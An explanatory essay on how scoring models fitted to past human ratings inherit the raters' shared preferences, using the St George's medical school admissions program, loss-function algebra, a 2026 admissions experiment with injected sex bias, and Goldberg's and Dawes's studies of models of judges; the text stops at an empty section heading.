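# Why predictive systems trained on past ratings reproduce the preferences of the people who made them

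## What does a model learn when it is trained on past ratings?

Universities, employers and research funders often receive more applications than their staff can read carefully, and many use software to score or rank them. Developers commonly build such software by fitting a statistical model to earlier human judgments, such as admission grades, hiring decisions or performance reviews, so that it predicts how the same judges would have assessed a new case. The model tends to reproduce whatever the judges consistently favoured, whether or not it had much to do with how good the applicants were. In an early and well-documented case, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program in the 1980s to decide which applicants would get an interview.

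### The admissions program at St George's

The school had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places a year. Lowry and Macpherson (1988), in the *British Medical Journal* editorial *A Blot on the Profession*, wrote that about a quarter of applicants got an interview and roughly 70% of those received an offer. The school therefore rejected most applicants on the basis of their forms alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the people who read the forms. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he thought a computer could take over this slow work. He also hoped it would remove inconsistencies in how the staff graded applicants.

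Franglen studied the selectors' decisions over a number of years and adjusted his program to match them, including every criterion they treated as relevant and not just academic results, according to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that later investigated the school. "The program aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors", the Commission wrote in its report (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). By 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. Some later accounts report this as agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, which is a different statistic. That year the computer and the human assessors both graded the applicants, and the school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors. By 1982 it did all the initial selection.

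The national application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth, and sorted people into "Caucasian" and "non-Caucasian". IEEE Spectrum reports that the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and that it deducted three on average for being a woman.

In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, recalls seeing the program score an applicant in November 1986. He asked William Evans, an administrator who was processing applications, to enter the applicant as a white man, and the program returned a score of 19. The same file entered as a non-Caucasian woman scored 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the man would get an interview and the woman a rejection. The 18-point gap equals the sum of the two penalties reported by IEEE Spectrum, although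 IEEE Spectrum describes the program as subtracting points and Collier describes it as adding them.

People inside the school had chances to stop the program. A senior committee reviewed it before the school formally adopted it and, by Collier's account, saw nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When other staff noticed that the program gave weight to names and places of birth, Franglen assured them that these rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke went to the Commission, which found the school guilty of discrimination. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records a minister's answer that the Commission's report was published on 25 February 1988 and that the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures. Three applicants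 it had earlier rejected received offers.

The number of people who were denied an interview is less certain than the often repeated figure suggests. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year were denied one because of their sex or racial origin. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) also gives a figure of up to 60, but for a single year and counting only non-Caucasian candidates, so it leaves out Caucasian women. Both figures are upper limits, not estimates of the likely number.

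Lowry and Macpherson thought the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...". The Commission agreed, and Franglen's defence that the rules came from past admissions is consistent with this view. But the correlation alone does not prove it, because a program can match a panel's gradings closely overall and still penalise one group somewhat more, or somewhat less, than the panel did. Collier reports that when he confronted Franglen, the reply was "It used to be worse", which could refer to an earlier version of the program or to the selectors before it.

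Franglen tuned his program by hand, and it was not a learning system in the modern sense. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, describes the old admission files as the program's training data. That works as an analogy, but according to the Commission, Franglen observed his colleagues and changed the weights himself. He put sex and ethnicity into the program knowingly, as Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out, whereas present-day systems find correlations in past data automatically. Inside Higher Ed reports that the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin began using a system of this newer type, called GRADE, in 2013 to help choose its PhD students and later abandoned it.

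The difference affects who is to blame for the penalty and how easily it can be found. At St George's, anyone with access could find the penalty written into the program, while in a learned model nobody has to write it or even think of it. But in both cases the penalty arises because a person or a procedure adjusts the scores until they match people's past decisions.

### Labels, features and true quality

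In machine learning, that adjustment is called training. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain it with a spam filter. A developer collects a million emails, 60% of which people have marked as spam. Each email has features, which are recorded facts the model may use, such as its length, sender, words and spelling errors. Each also has a label, which is the recorded answer, spam or not spam. During training, the computer looks for combinations of features that go with each label. The resulting model can then predict how a person would label an unseen email. In their example, if a message has certain characteristics, there is a 99% chance that a human would label it as spam.

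At St George's, the label was the panel's grading of an application, and the features were the facts on the form, such as academic record, sex, surname and place of birth. Franglen's years of adjustments served as the training. The true quality, which the school presumably wanted to know, was how good a medical student, and eventually how good a doctor, each applicant would become. Neither the form nor the panel's grade recorded it.

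The distinction hardly matters for spam, because people roughly agree on what spam is and a reader's verdict is close to being the thing itself, but it matters a great deal in hiring. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on work by the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, asks whether a "good" employee is, for example, the one who sells the most or the one who is never late. An employer has to choose a measure that its records contain, and an old rating is often the easiest choice.

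Labels also differ in how much opinion they contain. Whether a borrower repaid a loan is an event, while a panel's grade for an application form is a judgment. People can also express judgments without giving formal ratings. In 2013 Google's advertising system was showing more ads that hinted at an arrest record on searches for African-American-sounding names than on searches for white-sounding ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius presume that the system had analysed which ads users clicked on most. If they are right, the clicks served as labels, and the millions of people who supplied them didn't know they were rating anything.

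The 90–95% correlation measured how well the program matched the panel, and no comparison with the panel could have shown whether the panel was right. If the selectors were in fact marking down applicants with non-European names, deleting the 15-point penalty for such names would have made Franglen's scores match theirs less well, and the program would have looked less accurate. The London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* (2020) says the program was accurate partly because it mimicked the panel's prejudices.

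Admissions through clearing provide some indirect evidence about the quality of the applicants the program marked down. Clearing is the late round in which British universities fill places still empty after the school-leaving exam results. Younge reports that 37% of non-Caucasians got into St George's through clearing, against 11% of Caucasians. This is what one would expect if the screening had turned away many candidates whose results then proved good enough, but exam grades are only part of what makes a doctor, and applicants can end up in clearing for other reasons.

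The same figures help explain why the school noticed so little. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school, so St George's looked better than its neighbours from the outside. But the makeup of the student body doesn't show how the screening treated applicants. Measuring that would also require knowing the race of everyone who applied, which nobody was recording at the time.

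### Quality, preference and error

A rating, then, is not a clean reading of true quality. It helps to think of it as a sum:

rating = true quality + shared preference + random error

Raters share a preference when they repeatedly rate some kinds of case higher or lower than their true quality warrants. Random error is variation unrelated to the features of the case, such as when a reader is tired or finds an application dull after reading three brilliant ones.

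Suppose two applicants, Ann and Ben, both deserve 70 points out of 100. The selectors tend to take 6 points off anyone from a school they have never heard of, and Ben went to one. On Monday the random error is +2 for Ann and +3 for Ben, so Ann gets 72 and Ben gets 67. If other readers had graded the forms on Tuesday, the errors might have been −3 and +4, giving Ann 67 and Ben 68. Ben loses the 6 points in both cases, but nobody would suspect it from Tuesday's two grades.

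The inconsistencies Franglen hoped to remove were random errors, and he succeeded in removing them. Such a program gives the same file the same score no matter who runs it. But the panel's preference was consistent, so a program built to reproduce the panel's consistent judgments would keep it. An institution that sees its gradings become more uniform may easily conclude that they have become fairer.

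Raters can also share an error that is not a preference in this sense. When the British government cancelled school exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to work from teachers' assessments, which consistently overestimate how pupils will do, as the London Review of Books essay explains. Some pupils fall short of their potential each year, and teachers cannot predict which ones. If every teacher overestimated every pupil by the same amount, the grades would be too high but the pupils would still be in the right order. A ranking goes wrong when the gap between the label and true quality differs between kinds of case, which is what label bias means. Schools could produce such differences by approaching the task in different ways, and Ofqual expected that they would.

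When one group has lower ratings on average, we cannot tell from the ratings alone how much of the difference comes from quality and how much from preference. Collier avoided this problem, at least for the program, by changing the sex and ethnicity on a single file. The academic record stayed the same, so it could not have caused the 18-point difference.

The 15 points did not measure poor English, because the applicants at St George's had all come through the national application form and would all have had good English. Lowry and Macpherson thought selectors in medicine might use a foreign name as a rough sign of poor English, which does matter in a doctor. This is one version of the argument that a name or a sex carries real information about how an applicant will do.

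Most of the literature is about race and sex, partly because the law forbids discrimination on those grounds, but a model can learn other preferences in the same way. Raters may favour graduates of famous universities, a certain style of writing, or people who remind them of themselves. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), a review that discusses the national grading of British universities' research, lists institutions, research methods, career stages, types of output and negative findings as things assessors might be biased about. Suppose that reviewers habitually give papers from well-known departments half a grade more than the work deserves. A model trained on their grades, with the department among its features, would fit those grades better by adding the half grade, just as Franglen's program fitted past decisions better by subtracting points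 for a surname. If no protected group is affected, perhaps nobody will think to look for the bias.

A model trained to predict past ratings can be expected to reproduce the raters' shared preference in its own scores, because that preference is part of what it has to predict. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, raises the concern that if earlier decisions reflected the disadvantages of certain groups, models trained on them may undervalue applicants from those groups.

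A model reproduces the raters' preferences only if three conditions hold. First, the preference has to recur, because a model can learn little from the quirk of one reader who graded a handful of files. Second, the features have to carry some trace of whatever the raters reacted to, even if only indirectly. At St George's, surname and place of birth served as proxy features, which reveal a fact the model was not given. Third, the label has to be the rating itself. A model trained on a later outcome, such as the exam results of the students who got in, can behave quite differently. In some circumstances, more bias against a group in past selection makes such a model more favourable to that group.

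Whether an inherited preference keeps anyone from getting a place depends on how people use the score. At St George's, the score determined who got an interview. In the admissions process that *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* examined, the scores only guided reviewers' attention, and trained staff made every final decision after reading the whole application.

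## How does training turn the raters' preferences into the model's scores?

Franglen adjusted his weights by hand, whereas a learning algorithm adjusts a model's weights to minimise the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. The choice of loss determines what a well-fitted model's score means, and the common losses each give it an exact meaning.

### What a fitted score is

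For numerical ratings, the usual loss is squared error, which is the difference between prediction and label, squared and then averaged over all cases. Suppose three applicants have identical features and the readers gave them 12, 13 and 17. The model has to give all three the same score because it can't distinguish between them. A score of 13 produces squared errors of 1, 0 and 16, which add up to 17. A score of 15 produces 9, 4 and 4, which also add up to 17. The lowest possible total is 14, which comes from a score of 14, the average of the three ratings, with squared errors of 4, 1 and 9.

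For any set of ratings, the average squared error of a score c equals the variance of the ratings plus the squared distance between c and their mean. Only the second part depends on c, so the error is smallest when c equals the mean. For each combination of features, the score from a model trained to minimize squared error therefore approaches the average rating that people gave to cases with those features. *Classification*, a textbook chapter on fairness in machine learning, describes the ideal result as a "statistical lookup table".

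Twenty yes/no features allow more than a million combinations, so most cells in that table would be empty in any school's files. A model therefore fits a formula to the cases it has and uses it to score the rest. An applicant whose exact combination no reader ever saw still gets a score based on how readers treated similar applicants.

Accept/reject decisions work in much the same way. If we code an acceptance as 1 and a rejection as 0, the average label is the fraction accepted. Developers usually fit models to such labels by minimizing log loss, which for a prediction p is −log p if the panel accepted the applicant and −log(1 − p) if it did not. If the panel accepted a fraction q of the applicants with certain features, the average loss for those applicants is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p equals q. So if the panel accepted 30% of men and 20% of women with the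 same grades, and sex is among the features, the model's scores approach 0.30 for those men and 0.20 for those women.

The loss matters most when only some of the raters hold a preference. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) lists the best possible predictor for each standard loss, and for absolute error (the size of the difference, without squaring) it is the median label. Suppose ten readers grade the same kind of file, and seven give it 14 while three give it 9 because they dislike the applicant's school. A model trained with squared error would predict the mean, 12.5, which is a penalty of 1.5 points, while one trained with absolute error would predict the median, 14, which is no penalty. If seven of the ten disliked the school, the median would be 9 and the model trained with absolute error would apply the full five-point penalty.

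These calculations don't include true quality. If two schools had identical files and grades, but the grades were exactly right at one school and two points too low for every woman at the other, any training procedure would produce the same model at both because it would receive the same data. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) warn that algorithms trained on badly measured stand-ins "can reproduce and scale up racial bias", and consider this kind of bias harder to detect than others.

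### Where the preference enters

Write Y for an applicant's true quality and B for whatever the raters added to it or took off, so that the label is Y + B. B contains the shared preference and the random error together. Let E[ · | X] stand for the average among cases with features X. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[Y + B | X] = E[Y | X] + E[B | X]

The left side is the score that a model fitted by squared error approaches. The first term on the right is the best estimate of quality that the features allow, which is what the user wanted. The second term is the average amount that raters added for cases like this one, including any shared preference that the features can reveal. The equation also applies to accept/reject labels if Y is 1 for applicants who deserved a place and 0 for the rest, in which case B is +1 for a wrongful acceptance and −1 for a wrongful rejection.

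In the earlier example, the selectors took 6 points off Ben because they had never heard of his school. If the school is among the features, the average of B for applicants like Ben is −6, so the model also takes off 6 points. Suppose instead that the developer leaves the school out, and that one in four applicants with Ben's record went to an unfamiliar school. The average of B for that record is now −1.5, so the model takes 1.5 points off everyone who has it. Ben's penalty falls from 6 points to 1.5, and if Ann has the same record, she loses 1.5 points as well, even though the selectors knew her school. The raters' penalty still lowers the scores, but it lowers Ann's and Ben's equally.

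*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) analyzes linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of the features. The weights are correct on average if the error in the label is uncorrelated with both the features and the true outcome. But if the label error is correlated with the features, the model's prediction errors are too, so its predictions are systematically wrong for some kinds of cases.

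### A preference that depends only on group

Proposition 2 in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows how much of a preference between two groups will reach the model. The paper measures a model's bias with a correspondence test, which changes only the signs of sex in an application and compares the two scores. Collier did this with a single file in 1986. The paper defines the bias as the male version's score minus the female version's, averaged over all applicants.

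The proposition applies only if B is unrelated to anything else in the application within each group, though B may depend on the group itself. Raters who add points for every man satisfy this condition, even if the number of points varies at random from one man to the next. Raters violate it if they mark down only the women who apply to train as surgeons.

Under this condition, a file's contents affect the average of B only through what they reveal about the applicant's sex. Call the probability that the applicant is a man, given the features, π. Let β(m) and β(f) be the average of B for men and for women. Then the average of B for a file is

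π β(m) + (1 − π) β(f) = β(f) + [β(m) − β(f)] π

Swapping the signs of sex in the file leaves β(m) and β(f) alone and changes only π. Subtracting the female version from the male version gives the proposition:

bias with the raters' labels = bias with true labels + [β(m) − β(f)] × average change in π

The raters' contribution to the model's bias is therefore the gap in B between the groups, multiplied by how strongly the features reveal the group. Training gives weight to signs of sex because they help predict the labels, even if the developer builds nothing to guess sex.

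Suppose raters add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. If π is the probability that a file belongs to a man, the file's expected adjustment is π × 1 + (1 − π) × (−1), or 2π − 1.

| Features | π, male version | π, female version | Adjustment, male version | Adjustment, female version | Added gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex recorded on the form | 1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2.0 |
| Strong signs of sex | 0.95 | 0.05 | +0.9 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
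| Weak signs of sex | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| No signs of sex | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The program at St George's had each applicant's sex as an input, as in the top row. In the lower rows, the model adjusts scores using signs of sex in the file rather than sex itself. It adds 0.6 points for a woman whose file looks like most men's files (π = 0.8), although the raters, who knew she was a woman, would have subtracted a point. A man with an unusually feminine file can lose points in the same way.

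The formula's other term, the bias with true labels, can be nonzero because a model trained on fair labels can still treat the two versions differently.

### The 2026 admissions experiment

Isley and colleagues tested this on 1,112 applications that a large master's programme in public policy received in 2025–26. Each application contained a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation and some short essays. Admissions officers had scored the applications from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

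The researchers treated the officers' scores as the true quality, Y, and made biased labels by adding a random amount with an average of b to each man's score and subtracting a random amount with the same average from each woman's. This created an average gap of 2b between the groups. They varied b from 0 to 2.5, so the gap reached five points at the largest setting.

The researchers turned the documents into text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. Nobody decides what each number stands for. The researchers kept 250 numbers for each of the four types of document and added some structured data, but left out sex and other demographic fields. The documents still contained the applicants' names, and letter writers referred to applicants as "he" or "she".

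They fitted a ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of these features and penalizes large weights. The penalty matters because, with about 1,000 features and only 1,112 applicants, an ordinary regression could match the training labels closely by chance. Each applicant's score came from a model fitted without that applicant's file.

Models trained to predict sex from the embeddings did so almost perfectly, with an AUC (area under the curve) of 99.6%. The AUC is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would give 50%, while 99.6% means ranking about one pair in 250 in the wrong order.

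The proposition's prediction also depends on how far π moves when the signs of sex change. Isley and colleagues used language models to produce a male and a female version of each application, changing pronouns, titles, family terms, gendered job names and single-sex organisations. They replaced the applicant's name with that of a past applicant of the appropriate sex from the same country. On average, π differed by 0.91 between the two versions. At the largest setting, the formula therefore predicts that the labels add 5 × 0.91, or about 4.6 points, to the gap between the two versions.

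The measured gaps broadly followed the prediction as b grew, starting slightly below zero because the model without any injected advantage favoured the female versions by 0.64 points (± 0.56). The setup favoured close agreement, because the injected preference had exactly the form that the proposition requires and ridge regression is linear in its labels. For a given penalty, the weights fitted to Y + B are the weights fitted to Y plus the weights fitted to B. B is a constant, plus 2b for men, plus noise. Fitting to B therefore gives roughly the weights of a model that predicts sex, multiplied by 2b, so the biased admissions model is almost exactly a quality model plus a scaled-up sex predictor.

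However, nobody could have derived the 0.91 or the effect on admissions from the algebra. When the researchers admitted the top 20% by predicted score, the share of women fell steeply as b grew and was effectively zero at b = 2.5. At that setting, a woman needed an original score five points higher than a man's to get the same label on average, and most original scores lay within a seven-point range. The admitted group's average original score also fell, because the models ranked men with lower original scores above women with higher ones.

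All of this bias was injected, so the experiment shows how a preference passes from labels to scores but gives no evidence that the real admissions officers had one. When Isley and colleagues looked for such a preference, adjusting for several hundred criteria that the officers considered relevant, they found that men scored 0.17 points higher than women, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41). Nobody knows B in real ratings, whereas a researcher who injects the bias knows its size exactly and can check how much of it appears in the model's scores.

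Several variations gave similar results. With a different embedding model, the AUC for sex was 98.2%, almost as high as before, but π moved by only 0.67 when the signs of sex changed. That would reduce the added gap at the largest setting from about 4.6 points to about 3.4. A high AUC shows that the features contain information about sex, but AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, and the added gap depends on how far the probability moves. Random forests, which average many decision trees and are not exactly linear in their labels, also picked up the injected preference, but their gaps followed the formula less closely. The researchers also injected an advantage for white applicants, using only domestic applications. The embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%, and the models' selections again reproduced the preference, but there were no race-swapped applications to measure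 the gap directly.

### When a better fit to the ratings is worse

Developers normally keep a feature if it helps the model predict the labels, but this can be a mistake when the labels are biased. In the earlier example, raters add a point for men and subtract one for women. If half the applicants are women, and men and women with the same record are equally good, adding sex to the features lets an ideal model account for the raters' adjustments, which reduces its average squared error against the ratings by exactly 1. But it also moves every score one point away from the best estimate of quality, so the average squared error against true quality rises by exactly 1, which the developer doesn't see.

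In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a general condition under which adding a feature to a model doesn't improve its predictions of the true outcome. They compare two models fitted ideally to the same biased label, one of which uses an extra feature. If, among cases that are otherwise alike, the fuller model's predictions have a zero or negative correlation with the true outcome, the simpler model predicts that outcome at least as well, and strictly better if the extra feature changes the predictions at all. When the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, more information generally helps.

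Their main example is arrests, which courts use as a stand-in for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. It takes fewer offences to build up that record there, so this person has probably offended less. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, this person is also less likely to offend in future, yet more likely to be arrested. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as a feature, will therefore score this person as the higher risk, even though the other is more likely to offend.

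The same could happen with performance reviews. If managers underrate women, a woman has probably done better work than a man with the same past review. A model that predicts the next review from the last review and the employee's sex can still score her lower than him, because the next manager is likely to underrate her too.

Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, also tested how bias passes through embeddings. They used 24,000 synthetic résumés with two sets of scores, one fair and one biased against women. They trained models on the biased scores, with embeddings of a short biography among the features, and repeated this with nine embedding models. Sex was predictable from the original biographies with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. The researchers then took the 100 best candidates by the fair scores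 and counted how many each model also placed in its top 100. The models' top 100s included 90% to 98% of the men in that group but only 35% to 47% of the women, even though the researchers had chosen the models' settings partly to bring men's and women's scores closer together.

The model using GloVe, an older set of word embeddings, matched the biased scores most closely. Its average error was 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it found 35% of the best women. The model using OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an average error of 0.074 and found 47%. But matching the biased scores less closely did not always make a model fairer, since another model had twice GloVe's error and also found 35%.

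### What a model cannot reproduce

A model can reproduce a preference only through its features. Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Bias in Multimodal AI* by training the same kind of small neural network on different inputs from their collection of synthetic résumés. They computed a fair score for each candidate from 12 features covering education, experience, languages and similar merits, then lowered the scores of one sex. They compared the networks' scores for men and women using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

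The divergence was 0.452 when sex was among the inputs. It was close to zero when the inputs were only the 12 merits, which the researchers had generated without reference to sex, even though the labels were just as biased. They then added 20 numbers that a face-recognition network had computed from a photograph of the candidate's face, and the divergence rose to 0.171. Nobody had trained that network to recognise sex, but faces show it, and the scoring network learned to use this information because it helped to match the labels.

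The network given only the merits also matched the biased scores worst. But real files usually contain clues to a person's sex. *Classification* explains that a feature only slightly correlated with sex, such as whether someone visits the website Pinterest, can still help a model guess sex accurately when combined with many others. Leaving out the field for sex therefore often does little to reduce the bias.

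The form of the model also limits which preferences it can reproduce. Suppose raters take 4 points off women who apply to train as surgeons and treat everyone else fairly. Half of all applicants are women, and a quarter of each sex apply for surgery. A decision tree can express this rule by splitting applicants first by specialty and then by sex, but a model that only adds one weight for sex and one for specialty cannot. Its best fit by squared error takes 1 point off women relative to men in every specialty, and 2 points off applicants for surgery relative to everyone else of the same sex. Women applying for surgery lose fewer points than the raters took from them, while women in other specialties and men in surgery lose points that no rater took. This preference also does not meet the condition of Proposition 2, because B depends on specialty as well as sex. An ideal model would still add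 the average of B given the features to its scores, but that average no longer reduces to a single gap multiplied by a change in π.

Finally, fitting methods such as ridge regression shrink weights towards zero by penalising large ones, which can weaken a preference that rests on a few features or appears in few files. When Isley and colleagues injected a preference for applicants who had majored in business, economics or engineering, they had to exempt the three features recording those majors from the penalty. In models based on the admissions staff's own criteria, which included the applicant's major, changing the signs of sex made almost no difference to the score. But the models still learned to overvalue the three majors, which were held mostly by men in this pool, and the average original score of the people they selected fell as the injected advantage grew.

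## Why does random error mostly cancel out while a shared preference stays?

Suppose 400 applicants have identical records and each deserves 14 points out of 20. The readers make random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, so single ratings commonly fall between 10 and 18. The average of all 400 ratings varies much less, because some ratings are too high and others too low, and these errors mostly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average of n ratings has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 0.1 points for 400 ratings.

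Suppose readers take 1 point off for the school that all these applicants attended. Every rating includes the same −1, so the average does too, and is about 13, give or take 0.1. More ratings bring the average closer to 13, not 14. Its mean squared error, measured from the deserved 14, is 1² + 2²/n, where the first term is the square of the penalty and the second is the remaining random error.

| Ratings averaged | Standard deviation from random error | Shared penalty | Mean squared error |
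|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.16 |
| 400 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.00 |

Training does the same averaging across many kinds of case at once. Random error in the labels makes a regression's weights less precise, but it doesn't push them in any particular direction. The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1972) explained in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that when weights are standardised, so that all variables are on a common scale, random error in the label shrinks them all by the same factor on average and doesn't change the ranking of applicants. A shared preference changes the ranking because it changes some weights and not others.

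More data of the same kind also make the preference easier to learn. With four applicants from the disliked school and four from another, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a gap of 1 point could easily be chance. With 400 from each school, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 points, and the same gap is about seven times the standard deviation.

Fitting methods that shrink weights, such as ridge regression, add a second reason. Suppose half the applicants went to the disliked school, and the method adds 25 times the squared weight to the total squared error. On average, the fitted penalty is then n/(n + 100) of the readers' penalty, where n is the number of applicants. If the readers' penalty is one point, the fitted penalty is 0.5 points with 100 applicants, 0.8 with 400 and 0.99 with 10,000. A developer who gathers more files to improve the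 model will therefore reproduce the readers' preference more fully.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, studied this problem in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which cases people label next. In simulations and on real data, they found that collecting more labels can make bias worse if the developer treats biased labels as correct. Choosing the new cases with a fairness rule did not necessarily help, because the rule relied on the same labels. They also point out that methods for learning from unreliable labellers usually assume the noise is random, which excludes biases the labellers share.

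### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

By 1970 psychologists were testing what happens when a model removes a judge's random error. They called the method bootstrapping, though it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings from an earlier study in which 29 clinical psychologists each judged the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients. Each profile consisted of 11 scores from the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and the psychologists rated each profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against the diagnoses.

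For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a regression that predicted the psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores, without using the diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of .28 with the diagnoses, while the typical model's predictions had a correlation of .31. 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

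Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, which can only lower accuracy. A regression, like Franglen's program at St George's, rates the same profile the same way every time.

The lens model equation shows how large this gain is and what can offset it. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats both the judgment and the true answer as functions of the same features. The equation splits a judge's accuracy, r, into four quantities:

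r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ, the predictability of the truth, is the correlation between the diagnosis and the best weighted sum of the 11 scores. Rₛ, the predictability of the judge, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that fits them best. Inconsistent judges have a low Rₛ, and so do judges who combine the scores in ways that a weighted sum can't express. G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, so it measures how well the judge's weights match the ideal ones. C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge notices something real that a weighted sum misses, such as an informative combination of scores.

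A model of the judge is perfectly consistent and uses only the weighted sum, so Rₛ becomes 1, the term containing C disappears, and the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ. Goldberg calculated these quantities for the typical psychologist and for a composite judge, whose rating of each profile was the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability of the diagnosis (Rₑ) | .46 | .46 |
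| Predictability of the judge (Rₛ) | .77 | .89 |
| Match between the weights (G) | .68 | .72 |
| Match between the unexplained parts (C) | .08 | .13 |
| Accuracy of the judge | .28 | .35 |
| Accuracy of the model (G × Rₑ) | .31 | .33 |

For the typical psychologist, perfect consistency adds .31 × .23, or about .07, to the correlation. Dropping the unexplained part lowers it by about .05, so the model does slightly better than the psychologist. For the composite judge, perfect consistency adds only about .04, because averaging 29 ratings had already removed most of the random error. The loss is again about .05, so the model does slightly worse than the averaged ratings it imitates.

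Neither averaging nor modelling did much to correct the wrong weights. If each psychologist had misjudged the importance of the scores in a different way, averaging 29 of them should have brought G close to 1. It rose only from .68 to .72, which suggests that most of the misweighting was common to the group. With ideal weights, the model of the composite judge would have reached a correlation of .46 instead of .33. Although these psychologists were not favouring a sex or a school, they shared a tendency to rate some kinds of profile as more psychotic than the diagnoses warranted, and a model of their ratings did the same.

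Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning about this from the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser. They wrote that a model based on several judges removes the judges' inconsistency and idiosyncrasies. But if the judges have "common misconceptions" about the value of a piece of information, the model will also weight it wrongly.

### Graduate admissions at Oregon

Dawes published a similar comparison in 1971, using graduate admissions to the psychology department at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, his later article, describes it in more detail. In 1969, faculty members rated 111 students who had entered between 1964 and 1967, on a scale from 1 for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty to 5 for outstanding ones. The admissions committee's average rating of each student, made before admission, correlated only .19 with the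 later faculty rating. A model of the committee's ratings, which used the student's score on a standard entrance exam, undergraduate grade average, and the selectivity of their previous college, reached .25.

These figures are weak evidence on their own. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the .19 because the committee had changed its rating scale over the years, and with so few students the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.24 to .56. The faculty ratings were also judgments, so if the professors shared the committee's liking for graduates of certain colleges, that preference would have raised the committee's correlation and made the committee look more accurate than it was.

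In 1971 Dawes thought such models worked because they captured the valid principles that a judge followed only erratically. He added that the judge's departures from those principles must not be systematically related to the variables the judge considers. Errors caused by tiredness or headaches meet that condition, but a habit of marking down one college does not, and a model will treat the habit as another principle.

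A year later he wrote of this explanation, "I was wrong." An assistant had built 10,000 models for each of several prediction problems, using random weights with the correct sign, so that better grades, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favour. The random models' predictions had an average correlation of .39 with the Oregon faculty ratings, compared with .25 for the model of the committee and .48 for a model that weighted the three features equally. In Dawes's later article, random weights did better than models of the judges on three of the five data sets and slightly worse on the other two.

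Random weights can do this well because different weighted sums of the same features tend to rank people similarly. If two features are uncorrelated, a score that counts the first one double has a correlation of .80 with a score that counts the second one double. When the features are positively correlated, as grades and test scores usually are, the correlation between the scores is even higher. So a model can be more accurate than its judges without having learned any special skill from them or having the right weights. Its greater accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its weights are free of the judges' preferences.

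### How large the gain is

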